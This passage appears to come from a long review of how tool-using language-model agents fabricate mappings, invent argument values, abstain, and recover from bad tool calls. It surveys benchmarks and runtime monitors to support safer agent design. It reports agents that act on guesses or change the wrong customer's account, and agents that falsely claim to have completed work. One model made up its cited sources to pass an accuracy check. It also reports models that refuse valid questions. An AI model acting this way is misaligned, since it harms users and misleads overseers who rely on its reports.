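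After renaming, EscapeGuard lowered the rate of wrong tool choices from 50.4% to 8.6% in Llama, from 47.5% to 7.1% in Qwen and from 31.4% to 4.3% in DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, without changing the prompt or the models' weights. The models could therefore use the definitions, but the definitions normally had too little influence on their choices. This is the best evidence that a model can choose the wrong tool even when the correct documentation is in its context.

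Llama's error rate with the original names also fell, from 22.7% to 7.5%, so some of the benefit had nothing to do with renaming. When the researchers raised attention to randomly chosen parts of the input, wrong tool choices fell from about 19% to 14.8%, averaged over two models and four benchmarks. EscapeGuard reduced them to 8.3%. Random attention therefore achieved about 40% of EscapeGuard's improvement, perhaps because some of the random tokens belonged to tool definitions.

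EscapeGuard only partly corrected errors in argument values. In a further test, the researchers changed the units or encodings that tools accepted, for example from Celsius to Fahrenheit. Llama still got 31.4% of these requests wrong with EscapeGuard, compared with 50.3% without it. Paying more attention to the new unit is not enough, because the model must also convert the value.

The experiments also used single requests with short tool lists, so it is unclear how well the method would work in a long agent session. The method slows the model by 4% to 6%, and each new model version needs new probes, which take 15 to 25 minutes to train. A bigger obstacle is that it requires access to the model's internals, so developers who use a model through a company's online service would need the company to add the method.

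Developers can still use closed-book elicitation, since it requires only the model's output. A developer could ask a model several times to write a call without showing it the tool's definition, and then adopt the names it uses most often. For the shop's refund tool, the model might consistently write `order_id` where the definition has `order_ref`. The low error rates in the aligned setting suggest that renaming the parameter to match would reduce errors.

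### Whether reasoning training increases invention

In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) found that several small and medium-sized models that reason before acting failed to notice when a tool was missing. Their benchmark, SimpleToolHalluBench, has two tasks, each based on the same 296 tools. In one, the model is given no tools. In the other, it is given only an irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. In both, the model should say that the necessary tool is missing. A second model judged whether the first had invented a tool or misused the irrelevant one.

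| Model and change | No tool available | Only an irrelevant tool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, reinforcement learning without a reasoning step | 34.8% → 41.4% | 54.7% → 63.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, reinforcement learning with a reasoning step | 34.8% → 90.2% | 54.7% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, compared with a version trained on a reasoning model's outputs | 34.8% → 74.3% | 54.7% → 78.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, compared with a version trained on a reasoning model's outputs | 62.5% → 96.3% | 99.7% → 100% |
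| Qwen3 8B, reasoning switched on | 4.1% → 5.4% | 36.2% → 56.8% |
| Qwen3 32B, reasoning switched on | 5.1% → 8.8% | 46.6% → 50.7% |

Both reinforcement learning runs used the same tool tasks and rewards, so comparing them tests the effect of the reasoning step. Yin and colleagues conclude that the increase in invention is more closely associated with reasoning than with reinforcement learning in general. But the model that reasoned also learned the tool tasks better. Its average reward rose from 0.22 to 0.45, while the other model's rose only to 0.28. Its larger increase in invention could therefore come from learning more thoroughly that tool calls earn rewards.

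Training on school mathematics problems, which involve no tools, also made the models invent tools more often. This counts against the idea that the models had merely learned a habit of calling tools. The researchers found that the mathematics training changed the model's activations more on tool requests than on mathematics problems, but they do not claim to have shown that this change caused the errors.

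The benchmark may also encourage the behaviour it measures. In the task with no available tools, the user asks for one by name, as in "Please use the `get_restaurant_address` tool", and the model has no tool list that contradicts the request. In the other task, reasoning models are instructed to think first and then call a function. These tests show whether a model will act without a suitable tool, which is a different problem from ignoring the correct name of a tool that exists.

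Telling the model trained with reasoning to use only the tools it was given made little difference. When it had no tools, it still invented them in 87.5% of cases. Yin and colleagues also tried direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. This lowered the rate to 55.8%, but the model's average reward on the tool tasks fell from 0.45 to 0.34.

Later work has not settled the question. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) repeats the findings to argue for training models to abstain, but does not retest them. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a debate about whether reasoning models hallucinate more in general. It cites evidence that reinforcement learning can increase hallucination when used alone but reduce it when combined with training on example answers. In Tzanis and Klontzas's biomedical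 test, the model that most often invented missing values ran without extended reasoning. The four stronger models in the renaming experiment also ran without it, so it is unknown whether reasoning would have helped them find the renamed tool.

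## Requests that have no counterpart in the schema or lack a required value

Sometimes a request has no correct mapping for the agent to find. Suppose a staff member at the constructed shop asks how many March orders went to the Central region. The manual lists only South, East, North and West, so no value of `rgn` stands for "Central". Or suppose the whole request is "Please refund the order that arrived broken". The refund tool requires an order number, and any of the six orders could be the broken one.

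In both cases the agent should abstain, which means declining to act or asking for the missing information. If it searches for `rgn = 5`, the database will return a count of zero, which looks like an ordinary answer. If it picks order 5004, a customer may get money for goods that arrived intact.

### Questions that the database cannot answer

In *PremiseSQL*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often models detect that a question has no sound translation into SQL. They took 1,800 questions from the Spider and BIRD benchmarks and made a flawed version of each by changing the question or the schema, with 200 questions for each of nine types of flaw.

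In the paper's opening example, a user asks about the "person with id 5", and it is unclear from the schema what kind of person that is. A model may silently map "person" to the `actor` table and write a query that runs. If the user meant someone other than an actor, the result describes the wrong person, and nothing in it shows that the model guessed.

Sixteen models answered all 3,600 questions under three prompts. Every prompt allowed a model to return no query and explain why.

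| Prompt | What it told the model | Flaws detected | Valid questions that got a query | Valid questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Write SQL to answer the question | 31.9% | 98.8% | 71.3% |
| Implicit | The question may contain errors, so assess it first | 67.2% | 90.3% | 65.2% |
| Explicit | The question is flawed | 93.1% | 52.3% | 39.9% |

Under the Base prompt, which gives no warning about flaws, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, detected 49.2% of them, compared with 28.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's scores also rose, from 26.1% for GPT-5.4 to 41.7% for GPT-6.1 Sol. But newer models were not always better. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash detected 24.7% of the flaws, while the older DeepSeek V3.2 detected 42.2%. Llama 4 Maverick detected 14.7%.

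Some flaws are much easier to notice than others. These are average detection rates under the Implicit prompt for the types closest to a missing mapping:

| Flaw | Example | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| The question asks for something the database doesn't record | An actor's email address | 92.3% |
| A vague concept has no agreed counterpart | "Impactful reviews" | 75.7% |
| The question omits a necessary condition | Prices on "that day", with no date given | 61.1% |
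| The researchers removed part of the schema that the query needs | "List the powers of Hunter Zolomon", with nothing to link characters to powers | 58.6% |
| A term fits several columns or calculations | "Highest sales", which could mean units or revenue | 24.2% |

Models were much better at noticing that the email address was missing from the schema than that Hunter Zolomon's powers were. One possible reason is that Spider and BIRD are public, so a model may remember the original tables and write the names that the researchers had removed. Another is that the removed-schema questions skipped the model and human review that filtered the other eight types, so a few may still have been answerable. Lin and colleagues did not test either explanation.

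Ambiguous terms were the hardest because the schema seems to contain a match. When a model searches for a sales column and finds one, nothing obvious prompts it to keep searching.

### How models make a flawed question answerable

One question in the study asks how many serious allergies a patient has. The table records each allergy's code and description but not its severity. Three models responded in different ways:

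- Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched the descriptions for the words "serious" and "severe" and called the question answerable.
- GPT-5.4 pointed out that the table has no severity field, then counted all the patient's allergies as "the closest interpretation".
- ChatGLM 5.1 explained that the number could not be determined and wrote no query.

Only the first response is a clear fabrication. Nothing in the database indicates that serious allergies have the word "serious" in their descriptions, so the patient could get a count of zero despite having a life-threatening allergy. GPT-5.4 reported that its query answered a different question, so it got credit for detecting the flaw but not for abstaining.

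Lin and colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 label 8,000 failures and kept a label only when both models applied it. The most common mechanism, found in 72.6% of the failures, was assumption injection, where a model adds an interpretation, value or substitute that nothing supports. This is very similar to a fabricated mapping. Assumption injection occurred in 89.2% of failures involving vague concepts such as "impactful reviews".

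The second mechanism, misuse of partial evidence, appeared in 10.8% of failures. A model might treat a few sample rows as the whole database, or deny that a column existed when it was in the schema the model was shown. Reinterpreting contradictory conditions and dropping a condition each accounted for less than 2%. About 16% of the failures had no label that both judges agreed on. The researchers left the removed-schema questions out of the sample because they could no longer recover exactly which parts of the schema the models had seen.

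Assumption injection fell from 81.0% of failures under the Base prompt to 31.1% under the Explicit prompt, while misuse of partial evidence rose from 1.5% to 58.1%. Total failures in the sample fell from 4,587 to 980, but the number involving misuse of partial evidence still rose, from about 67 to 569.

This is probably because the Explicit prompt states that there is a flaw, so the model looks for one, and a value missing from the sample rows is easy to point to. The same mistake can lead a model to reject a good question even without such a prompt. When asked "When did Roma host the Olympic Games?", Claude Opus 5.5 wrote no query because Roma was not among the rows it was shown. The tables could support the query, and running it would have shown whether they contained Roma.

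### Why a detection rate needs valid questions beside it

Under the Explicit prompt, Qwen3.5-397B detected 96.8% of the flaws in the benchmark but wrote a query for only 0.4% of the valid questions. This is close to the behavior of a program that calls every question flawed, which would detect every flaw but be useless. If Lin and colleagues had tested only flawed questions, Qwen3.5-397B would have looked like one of the most careful models in the study.

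The benefit of a warning also depends on how common flawed questions are. Half of the questions in the study are flawed, which is probably far more than in an ordinary office. Suppose that only 100 of 1,000 questions are. At the average rates in the study, the models would make these judgments:

| Prompt | Flawed questions rejected (of 100) | Valid questions rejected (of 900) | Rejections that are justified |
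|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit | 70 | 157 | 31% |
| Explicit | 96 | 611 | 14% |

Users who see six unjustified objections for every justified one will soon learn to ignore them.

Pairing each flawed question with its original also controls for the subject and the database. A model that rejects only the flawed version is most likely reacting to the flaw, while one that rejects both is probably reacting to the prompt or to something the two versions share.

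The Explicit prompt mainly tests suggestibility, since no developer would tell a model that every question is flawed. The Implicit prompt is a more realistic remedy, but its effect on valid questions varies by model. With it, Gemini 3.1 Pro detected 70.6% of the flaws and still wrote queries for 99.5% of the valid questions. DeepSeek V3.2 detected 89.8% of the flaws but wrote queries for only 45.5% of the valid questions.

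### Tool calls with a value left out

A missing value in a tool call can be easier to notice than a vague term, because the tool definition marks which arguments are required. Agents still invent such values. *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a user who wanted to add a company's stock to a watchlist but didn't name the company. The paper's baseline agent assumed the company was Apple and added AAPL. When the user named Zeta Corp, the agent added that stock too but left AAPL on the list. An agent trained with the paper's method asked for the company's name first.

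*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents correctly choose between acting and abstaining. The benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. One task in each pair is complete, and the other has a single change that should make the agent stop, such as a missing value, a broken tool or contradictory instructions. Asking a question and declining both count as abstaining. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it carries out the complete task and abstains from the other, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

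For missing values, the 17 models got an average of 51% of the pairs right. These are the results for four of them:

| Model | Both tasks right | Abstained, where it got the complete task right |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 76.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.3% | 73.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34.2% | 36.9% |

The second column distinguishes restraint from general ability. Claude Opus 4.7 was nearly as good as Gemini 3.1 Pro at noticing a missing value but failed more of the tasks that supplied every required value. Gemini 3 Flash handled most of those tasks, but when a value was missing, it usually went ahead anyway.

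Across all eight kinds of problem, the models completed 80.6% of the tasks they should have carried out and abstained correctly on 59.1% of the others. Success on one half of a pair did not make success on the other half more likely. Most of the failures to abstain correctly were of two kinds. In 19.7% of the runs where the agent should have abstained, it went ahead without objecting. In another 17.8%, it avoided the harmful action but never explained that there was a problem, so the user might think the work was done.

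The models are from before mid-2026, and each attempted every task only once, so small differences between them mean little.

### Abstaining every time

An agent that asks for a missing value in one run may invent it in another. *CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026) tested this by giving agents the same task three times. The agents are assistants in a simulated car, with 58 tools and 19 rules to follow, and another model plays the driver.

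In 90 of the 240 tasks, the researchers removed something the agent needed. When a driver wants the fastest route to Paris, for instance, the researchers can remove the route-finding tool, remove its destination argument, or make the tool return "unknown" instead of a list of routes. The agent must admit that it can't do what the driver wants. Another 50 tasks are ambiguous, and the agent has to look for the missing information itself and ask the driver only if it can't find it. If the car has stored the driver's preference for fast routes, asking which route to take counts as a failure.

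No model handled more than half of the ambiguous tasks correctly in all three attempts. GPT-5 got 68% of them right at least once but only 36% every time, and its failures usually came from acting too early. Reasoning models were better than others at reporting that something was missing, but even the best did so consistently on only about 60% of the tasks that called for it.

Later systems have improved on this, though how much is uncertain. In *TRACE*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote short guides for the agent and revised them after comparing its successes with its failures. The share of tasks that GPT-5.5 got right in all three attempts rose from 59.9% to 94.5%, but they had refined the guides on those same tasks. On 30 hidden tasks, their entry, which used GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 70%, compared with 50% for the baseline.

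*From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) describes an entry that used Claude Opus 4.8 and checked its drafts against the car's rules. Of the ten hidden tasks where something was missing, the system solved all ten at least once and seven every time. Of the ten hidden tasks that were ambiguous, it solved eight at least once and four every time. The agent could evidently recognise most of these problems, but not reliably. With only ten tasks of each kind, a single task changes the score by ten points.

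### How the surrounding program affects the score

*UniACE* (Zhu, Li et al., 2026) ran seven existing benchmarks with one shared harness, the program that supplies the prompt, runs the tools and manages the agent's loop. It did not test requests with a required value withheld, but two sets of requests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard test something similar. The agent should not make a call in the first set, where no available tool fits the request, but should in the second, where one does.

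| Model | Correctly made no call: original → shared harness | Correctly made a call: original → shared harness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93.7% → 77.7% | 75.0% → 81.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 79.9% → 79.8% | 81.3% → 37.5% |

The same Gemini model made many more unwarranted calls when only the surrounding program changed. Qwen appeared about as restrained as before, but it also stopped making many of the calls it should have made. That drop may be smaller than it looks, because all the scores in the last column are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that the set contains only about 16 requests.

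How often a model invents or abstains therefore depends partly on the harness, so a published abstention rate may not carry over to a different product.

### The case for reasonable defaults

An agent that asked about every unstated detail would be tiresome to use. If someone asks for flights to Tokyo without saying how many people are traveling, searching for one passenger is sensible because the user can see the assumption and easily change it. Many tools have defaults for this reason.

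Agents can often finish a job with incomplete information. In *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability*, Somerstep, Guha and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running on Kimi K2.5 about 3,200 workplace tasks that left out important values, which it could request from a simulated user. Most often the agent asked for only some of the missing values, yet it frequently completed the workflow. The researchers suggest that it could infer enough of the rest.

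However, this is only weak evidence in favor of guessing. The agent's tool calls were less accurate in these conversations than when it worked alone from a complete request, and its claims were less well supported by the tool results. The tools were also simulated, and a simulated tool may return a plausible result for an invented customer number that a real tool would reject.

Better evidence for defaults comes from cases where asking did harm. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users with different personas. In one task, the agent asked which year the user meant. All four users answered 2025 or 2026, but the website had data only for 2024, and the agent failed every time. When given the original request, the agent asked nothing and succeeded. If it had looked at the website first, it would have known there was only one year to choose from.

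Agents rarely ask clarifying questions. When users left out a requirement on information tasks in *PersonaCUABench*, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model asked in more than 5%. When agents did ask about the omitted requirement, they met it in only 10 of 33 cases.

Asking also can't help with a problem the agent doesn't know about. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) removed or blurred different parts of the instructions for 48 tasks and ran them with 20 combinations of model and harness. Agents completed far fewer tasks when the goal was unclear. When a restriction was unclear or missing, they completed almost as many as with the original instructions, but the share of runs that respected it fell by 73 percentage points.

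Huang and colleagues then estimated how much asking questions could have helped. For each run in which an agent had asked a question, they substituted the results that the same model and harness got with complete instructions. By this estimate, asking would have recovered some of the unfinished work but left most of the violations. An agent can notice that its instructions don't specify which file to use, but it has much less reason to suspect that they omit a rule. Breaking an undisclosed rule isn't fabrication, since the agent hasn't invented anything.

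### When to ask

The best policy depends on how much harm a wrong guess would do and how easily the user could correct it. An agent should be much more willing to guess the number of passengers for a search, where a mistake wastes a few seconds, than to guess which order to refund, where a mistake sends money to a stranger.

Current agents don't seem to be more careful with tasks that change something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, than with tasks that only ask for information. The *AgentAbstain* tasks are split about evenly between the two, and the models abstained correctly on 58.5% of the first kind and 61.8% of the second. A developer who wants more caution with changes may have to enforce it, for example by making the refund tool wait for a member of staff to confirm the order number.

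Before asking, an agent should check whether it can find the answer itself. The shop's agent could search for orders that match the details the staff member gave. If only one order matches, the agent doesn't need to ask. If three match, it can ask "Was it order 5001, 5003 or 5004?", which is much easier to answer than "What is the order number?"

### What separates a disclosed assumption from a fabrication

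Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, propose a standard for when an agent may act. Every claim that the action depends on must meet one of three conditions:

1. The agent has seen evidence that settles it.
2. The agent asked the user, and the user's answer supports the action.
3. The agent told the user about it while the action could still be undone.

The third condition covers reasonable defaults. Suppose the shop's agent replies, "I've assumed you mean order 5004, the most expensive one. Shall I refund it?" The agent is guessing, but it says so while there is still time to correct the guess. If it refunds the order first and mentions the assumption afterwards, the disclosure is honest but too late, unless the shop can reverse the payment. If it reports only that it has refunded the broken order, it has presented a guess as a fact.

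Mentioning a mapping is not enough if the agent doesn't make clear that it changes the question. In the allergy example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained that it was relying on the descriptions but presented this as a sound way to identify serious allergies, whereas GPT-5.4 made clear that its count answered a different question. A user could still miss that warning, because the models wrote their explanations in a separate field from the query, and an application might run the query and show only the number. The agents in the KAMI tests that reported figures for a company with a similar name could also have offered those figures as a suggestion if they had named the substitution.

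Zhao and colleagues also tested whether agents disclose their assumptions. A user asks the agent to cancel Sophia Silva's flight reservation, and the search returns one reservation but reports a total of two. Of 36 earlier agents, 23 cancelled the visible reservation in more than half of their runs. Only 6 did so when the search listed both reservations. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra looked up the second reservation and never cancelled either one without asking.

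The researchers then made the action reversible for 13 of the earlier agents. Agents that had held back before now acted more often, which would have been reasonable if they had told the user about the second match. But 11 of the 12 agents that acted mentioned the second match in at most half of the runs in which they acted.

An agent has no reason to doubt that it has the right record if the search result doesn't show that others might match. When the search returned only the first reservation, with no total and no warning, even the three newest models cancelled it in 93% to 100% of runs. Adding a note that other reservations might match cut this to under 15%, but it did so even when there was only one reservation and cancelling it was correct. A total or a complete list lets the agent act when one record matches and ask when several do.

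## What happens after the invented call is made

When an agent sends a call with an invented name or value, the database or tool can reject it, return nothing, return something plausible, or change the wrong record. In the constructed shop, the same request for a refund on the most expensive March order to the North can lead to all four:

| Outcome | The agent's call | What the agent gets back | What would reveal the mistake |
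|---|---|---|---|
| Error | A query with `region = 3` | A message that the column does not exist | The message itself |
| Empty result | A query with `rgn = 0` for "North" | No rows | The manual |
| Plausible wrong result | A query with `rgn = 1` for "North" | Order 5002, at 42500 cents | The manual |
| Write to the wrong record | `issue_refund` for order 5002 | A confirmation | Someone who knows which order arrived broken |

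Only the error shows the agent that something is wrong. The confirmation is the most misleading response because it looks like success.

### Errors

The KAMI agents often recovered after the database rejected an invented table name, but an error helps only if the agent responds correctly. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) point out in *Same Error, Different Recovery* that the correct response depends on the error. After a temporary failure, the agent should usually repeat the call. If an argument is wrong, it should correct the argument, and if it lacks permission, it should stop and tell the user.

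Open models often fail to repeat a call after a temporary failure. Five of six models with 7 to 35 billion parameters did so in at most 37% of cases, and one of those five never did.

Woo and colleagues then gave models a sentence stating the right next step and varied where it appeared. Putting it in a new user message after the failed call raised success on tasks with visible errors by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. The extra advice may account for part of that gain. The message made no measurable difference on a small set of 24 tasks that mixed visible errors with silently corrupted results.

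The experiment also showed that removing a failed call from the agent's context made Llama models much worse at deciding when to stop, even though a note still described the failure. Keeping the call and adding the note after it avoided the problem.

### Empty results

An empty result may be the right answer. None of the shop's six orders went to the East, so the correct query, with `rgn = 2`, returns no rows, just like the invented `rgn = 0`. Listing the stored codes doesn't show which one is correct, since only 1, 3 and 4 appear in the table. The agent has to check the manual, which lists 2 as the East and doesn't list 0.

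The factory agent that searched for `BOND-1` treated its empty result as proof of excellent quality. A program can prompt an agent to check an empty result before drawing a conclusion from it. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a program that runs an agent's data operations and checks them against what RADAR has observed in the data. When a filtered query returns no rows, RADAR inspects the values in the relevant columns and sends its findings to the agent along with the empty result. The agent then decides whether to accept the result or revise the query.

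RADAR can also reject some queries before they run. For example, if it has a complete list of a column's values and the list contains only `USA` and `Canada`, it blocks a search for `United States` and returns the real values. If the list is incomplete, it does not block the search, because `United States` could be among the missing values. This rule applies only to text. If it covered the shop's numeric codes, it would also block the correct query for the East.

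### Plausible wrong results

In *More Vulnerable than You Think*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents recover from a bad call already in their history. They took partial records of tasks that a model had solved correctly, added one faulty step and its result, and asked nine models to continue. In each of the 200 test cases, the faulty step called an irrelevant tool, left out the arguments, or changed an argument's name or value.

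The paper states that success fell by over 12% in most cases with faulty arguments and by less than 8% after a wrong tool choice. Its detailed results, which give the falls in percentage points, don't support either claim. Only 8 of the 27 results for faulty arguments show a fall of more than 12 points. Thirteen show a relative fall of more than 12%, which is still less than half. After a wrong tool choice, success fell by 14.4 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 8.9 points for the 70B version.

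The averages do support the weaker claim that agents recover better from a wrong tool than from a wrong argument:

| Faulty step | Average fall, three OpenAI models | Average fall, six open models |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant tool | 2.3 points | 6.7 points |
| No arguments | 3.0 points | 8.4 points |
| Wrong argument name | 5.0 points | 10.3 points |
| Wrong argument value | 3.7 points | 15.6 points |

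One likely reason is that the researchers picked the wrong tool at random from those unrelated to the task, so its output was easy to recognise as useless, whereas a wrong value can produce an answer of the expected kind. Model size also helped less with wrong values than with wrong argument names. After a wrong argument name, Qwen2.5 72B lost 2.2 points and the 7B version lost 8.4, but after a wrong value they lost 13.0 and 13.6.

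These models are old; the strongest is GPT-4o. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) ran a similar test on seven models, most only slightly newer. A program intercepted the agent's first call and replaced one value with another valid one, so a request for London's weather might become one for Manchester's. Across 1,085 pairs of runs, each with one altered run and one unaltered run, the share of wrong answers rose from 52.4% without the change to 74.5% with it. Where the altered call ran and no call failed the format check, the share rose from 26.3% to 71.0%.

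The change turned 286 correct answers into wrong ones. In 157 of those runs, the agent never repeated the call with the right value. In some of the others, the agent declined to answer, which is safer than reporting the wrong city's weather. The agents had usually written the right value themselves, so they could have noticed the mismatch. An agent that invented `rgn = 1` would see no mismatch, because the code would be the one it expected.

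There is evidence from newer models too, though the faults in that study come from the tool and not from the agent's call. ToolMaze, the benchmark that Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) introduce in *When Tools Fail*, replaces one tool's response with either an error message or a well-formed but wrong result, such as a negative number of items in stock. In the cases below, the fault is temporary, so the agent only has to notice it and call the tool again. These are the shares of tasks completed:

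| Model | No fault | Error message | Wrong result | Wrong result, after a general warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0% | 49.0% | 5.8% | 27.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3% | 59.8% | 6.8% | 43.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 75.8% | 60.0% | 8.0% | 14.8% |

It helped to warn the models in the prompt that tools might fail, so they could recognise some of the bad results but didn't usually check for them. Stronger models released since then may do better. However, order 5002 is harder to catch than a negative stock count, because nothing about it is impossible.

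### Automatic checks

Software can help check tool results. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) describes a program that learns rules from normal tool results, for example that a price is always positive. When a result breaks a rule, the program leaves the result unchanged but adds a notice that identifies the problem and lists tools the agent could use to recover.

On 80 difficult ToolMaze tasks with wrong results, the notices raised average completion across four models from 10.9% to 28.1%. When the notices left out the list of tools, the agents did no better than with no notice. Extra detail about the problem made no detectable difference. These agents already had a general warning about faults, so they apparently needed a suggestion of what to do next more than another reason for doubt.

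Yan and colleagues tested RADAR on 1,054 data analysis tasks and compared it with DS-STAR, an agent that repeatedly reviews its own plans and code. Both used DeepSeek V4 Flash. DS-STAR scored zero on 580 tasks, and in 405 of those (70%) it delivered a normal-looking wrong answer without reporting a problem. RADAR reduced these silent errors to 289.

The researchers also ran RADAR without each of its two main parts. One is the exploration stage, which finds relevant data and records where it came from and how much of each source the agent has seen. The other is the set of runtime checks, with their feedback and automatic repairs.

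| System | Silent errors | KramaBench score | DA-Code score | DABStep score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DS-STAR | 405 | 48.4 | 46.4 | 32.9 |
| RADAR without exploration | 409 | 61.6 | 48.9 | 44.2 |
| RADAR without runtime checks | 377 | 64.6 | 50.6 | 42.2 |
| Full RADAR | 289 | 72.3 | 52.9 | 52.4 |

Without exploration, RADAR made about as many silent errors as DS-STAR, even though the runtime checks were still on. This may be because a check can reject a choice only if there is evidence against it. RADAR still scored higher than DS-STAR in that condition, so a system can solve more tasks without making fewer silent errors.

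The improvement was mostly in errors that don't resemble fabricated mappings. Mistakes in transforming data, such as joining two top-five lists into a table of 25 rows, fell from 12.4% to 3.7% of delivered answers. Errors in choosing data or scope, which are closer to a wrong mapping, fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%.

Panthi and Abdelfattah's monitor and RADAR would probably both miss `rgn = 1`, because the column exists, the table contains that code, and order 5002 has an ordinary price. To catch the error, a check would have to compare the word "North" with the manual.

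### Writes to the wrong record

Zhao and colleagues, who ran the flight reservation tests, also measured how often agents change the wrong customer's account. In 87 retail tasks from tau-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, they added a second customer with the same name and zip code. The benchmark's lookup tool returns only the first match for a name and zip code, so when the added customer came first in the database, the agent saw only the wrong account.

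In that situation, 13 earlier agents changed the namesake's account in 23% of conversations. The figure was 26% when the simulated customer could give their street address if asked. When the real customer came first, no agent changed the wrong account.

The researchers then tried other lookup tools. These are the results with the customer who knew their street. For the lookups that return accounts, they are averages of the runs with the namesake first and the runs with the namesake second:

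| What the lookup does | Wrong account changed | Namesake's private data revealed | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the first match | 12.9% | 46.0% | 38.4% |
| Returns every match | 4.2% | 30.1% | 54.9% |
| Returns every match with part of the street hidden | 0.9% | 7.6% | 64.5% |
| Returns an account only if the street matches | 0% | 0% | 66.5% |

With no namesake in the database, the agents completed 66.0% of the tasks. Showing every match reduced wrong changes, but agents often read both profiles and revealed details from the namesake's. When the house number was hidden, agents read out the street names to find out which account was the customer's, and this revealed the namesake's street in nearly two thirds of eligible conversations.

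The street check avoided both problems because the server withheld every account until the agent supplied a matching street. If the customer tells the truth, this design guarantees the zeros, so the informative result is that the check didn't reduce completion. A real shop would need stronger proof of identity, since other people may know a customer's address.

Newer models made the same mistake. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each had 40 conversations in which the lookup returned only the first match, which was the namesake's account. Opus changed the wrong account in 11 and Sol in 7. In seven of its 11 cases, Opus had questioned whether it had the right account but went ahead. When the lookup showed every match, neither model changed the wrong account, but Opus completed only 2 of the 40 tasks and Sol only 9, mainly because they asked for an email address that the simulated customer did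 not have.

These agents chose the wrong one of two real customers who both matched the name and zip code, rather than inventing an account. As with `rgn = 1`, though, they acted without verification, in this case of which customer they were dealing with. They could have noticed the mistake because the namesake's account contained none of the orders that the customer was asking about.

In the reservation tests where the search reported two reservations but displayed only one, the 36 earlier agents acted in 8% of the runs in which they opened the second reservation and in 74% of the runs in which they didn't. This may simply be because agents that choose to look are more cautious. But when the researchers raised the reasoning effort of one model, gpt-oss-120b, from low to high, it went from opening the second reservation in under 10% of runs to over 90%, and it acted in fewer than 5%.

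If a tool returns only the first of several matches, more effort by the agent can't reveal the others. Such tools seem to be rare. Of the 418 lookup tools that Zhao and colleagues surveyed, only four clearly behave this way, and three of those are in benchmarks. It is more common for a tool to cut off a longer list without any indication. Outside benchmarks, about 40% of the tools that limit their results don't show that there are more.

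### The final report

After a wrong write, the agent's report may be the only thing the user sees. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 conversations from tau2-bench, the successor to tau-bench, with eight models including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The agents failed in 1,730 of them. In 616 of those failures (36%), the agent said in its last message that it had completed an action, although the final state of the system was wrong. An agent that wrongly refunded order 5002 and reported success would be one such case.

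These false claims made up 45% of failures in airline tasks and 47% in retail, but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated user can also check the state of the system. This suggests an independent check discourages or exposes false reports. The telecom tasks differ in other ways too, so Advani does not claim to have established the cause.

Agents can miss a mistake while they work or when they judge the finished job. Roy Chowdhury, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE* (unrelated to the car assistant method of the same name), classify the first as a monitoring failure and the second as an outcome evaluation failure, alongside failures of planning and action. They analysed about 10,000 records of seven models on four benchmarks and found that some patterns of failure recur across benchmarks and model families. They link these patterns to weak skills such as self-correction and tracking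 the current state, and recommend training that gives agents feedback on each step.

In the shop, accepting order 5002 without checking what region 1 means would be a monitoring failure. Reporting a successful refund because the tool returned a confirmation would be a failure to evaluate the outcome. Reading the order back wouldn't reveal the mistake, since it would only show that the order now has a refund. If the refund tool's confirmation included the region's name, as in "Refunded order 5002, delivered to the South", the agent and the member of staff could both notice the mistake.

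## How to measure fabricated mappings in agent evaluations

Most agent benchmarks compare the agent's final answer, or the final state of a database, with a reference. The resulting accuracy score helps people choose between models, but it doesn't measure how often a model invents mappings. To measure that, an evaluator also has to examine the agent's calls.

### Why accuracy is not enough

A wrong refund lowers an accuracy score by the same amount whether the agent invented a region code or sorted the amounts in the wrong direction.

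A correct answer can also hide a fabrication. If an employee asks how many orders went to the East, the invented `rgn = 0` and the correct `rgn = 2` both return a count of zero, so both queries score as correct.

Ye and Lin (2026), in *Fidelity Is Not Enough*, describe a case at the chipmaker Infineon, where they were testing models that extract figures from electronic component datasheets. One model passed the accuracy check on every figure without opening a datasheet, and it made up the passages it quoted as sources. A setting that forced its answers into a fixed format had also prevented it from calling tools. No one noticed the fault until a person read the log of tool calls.

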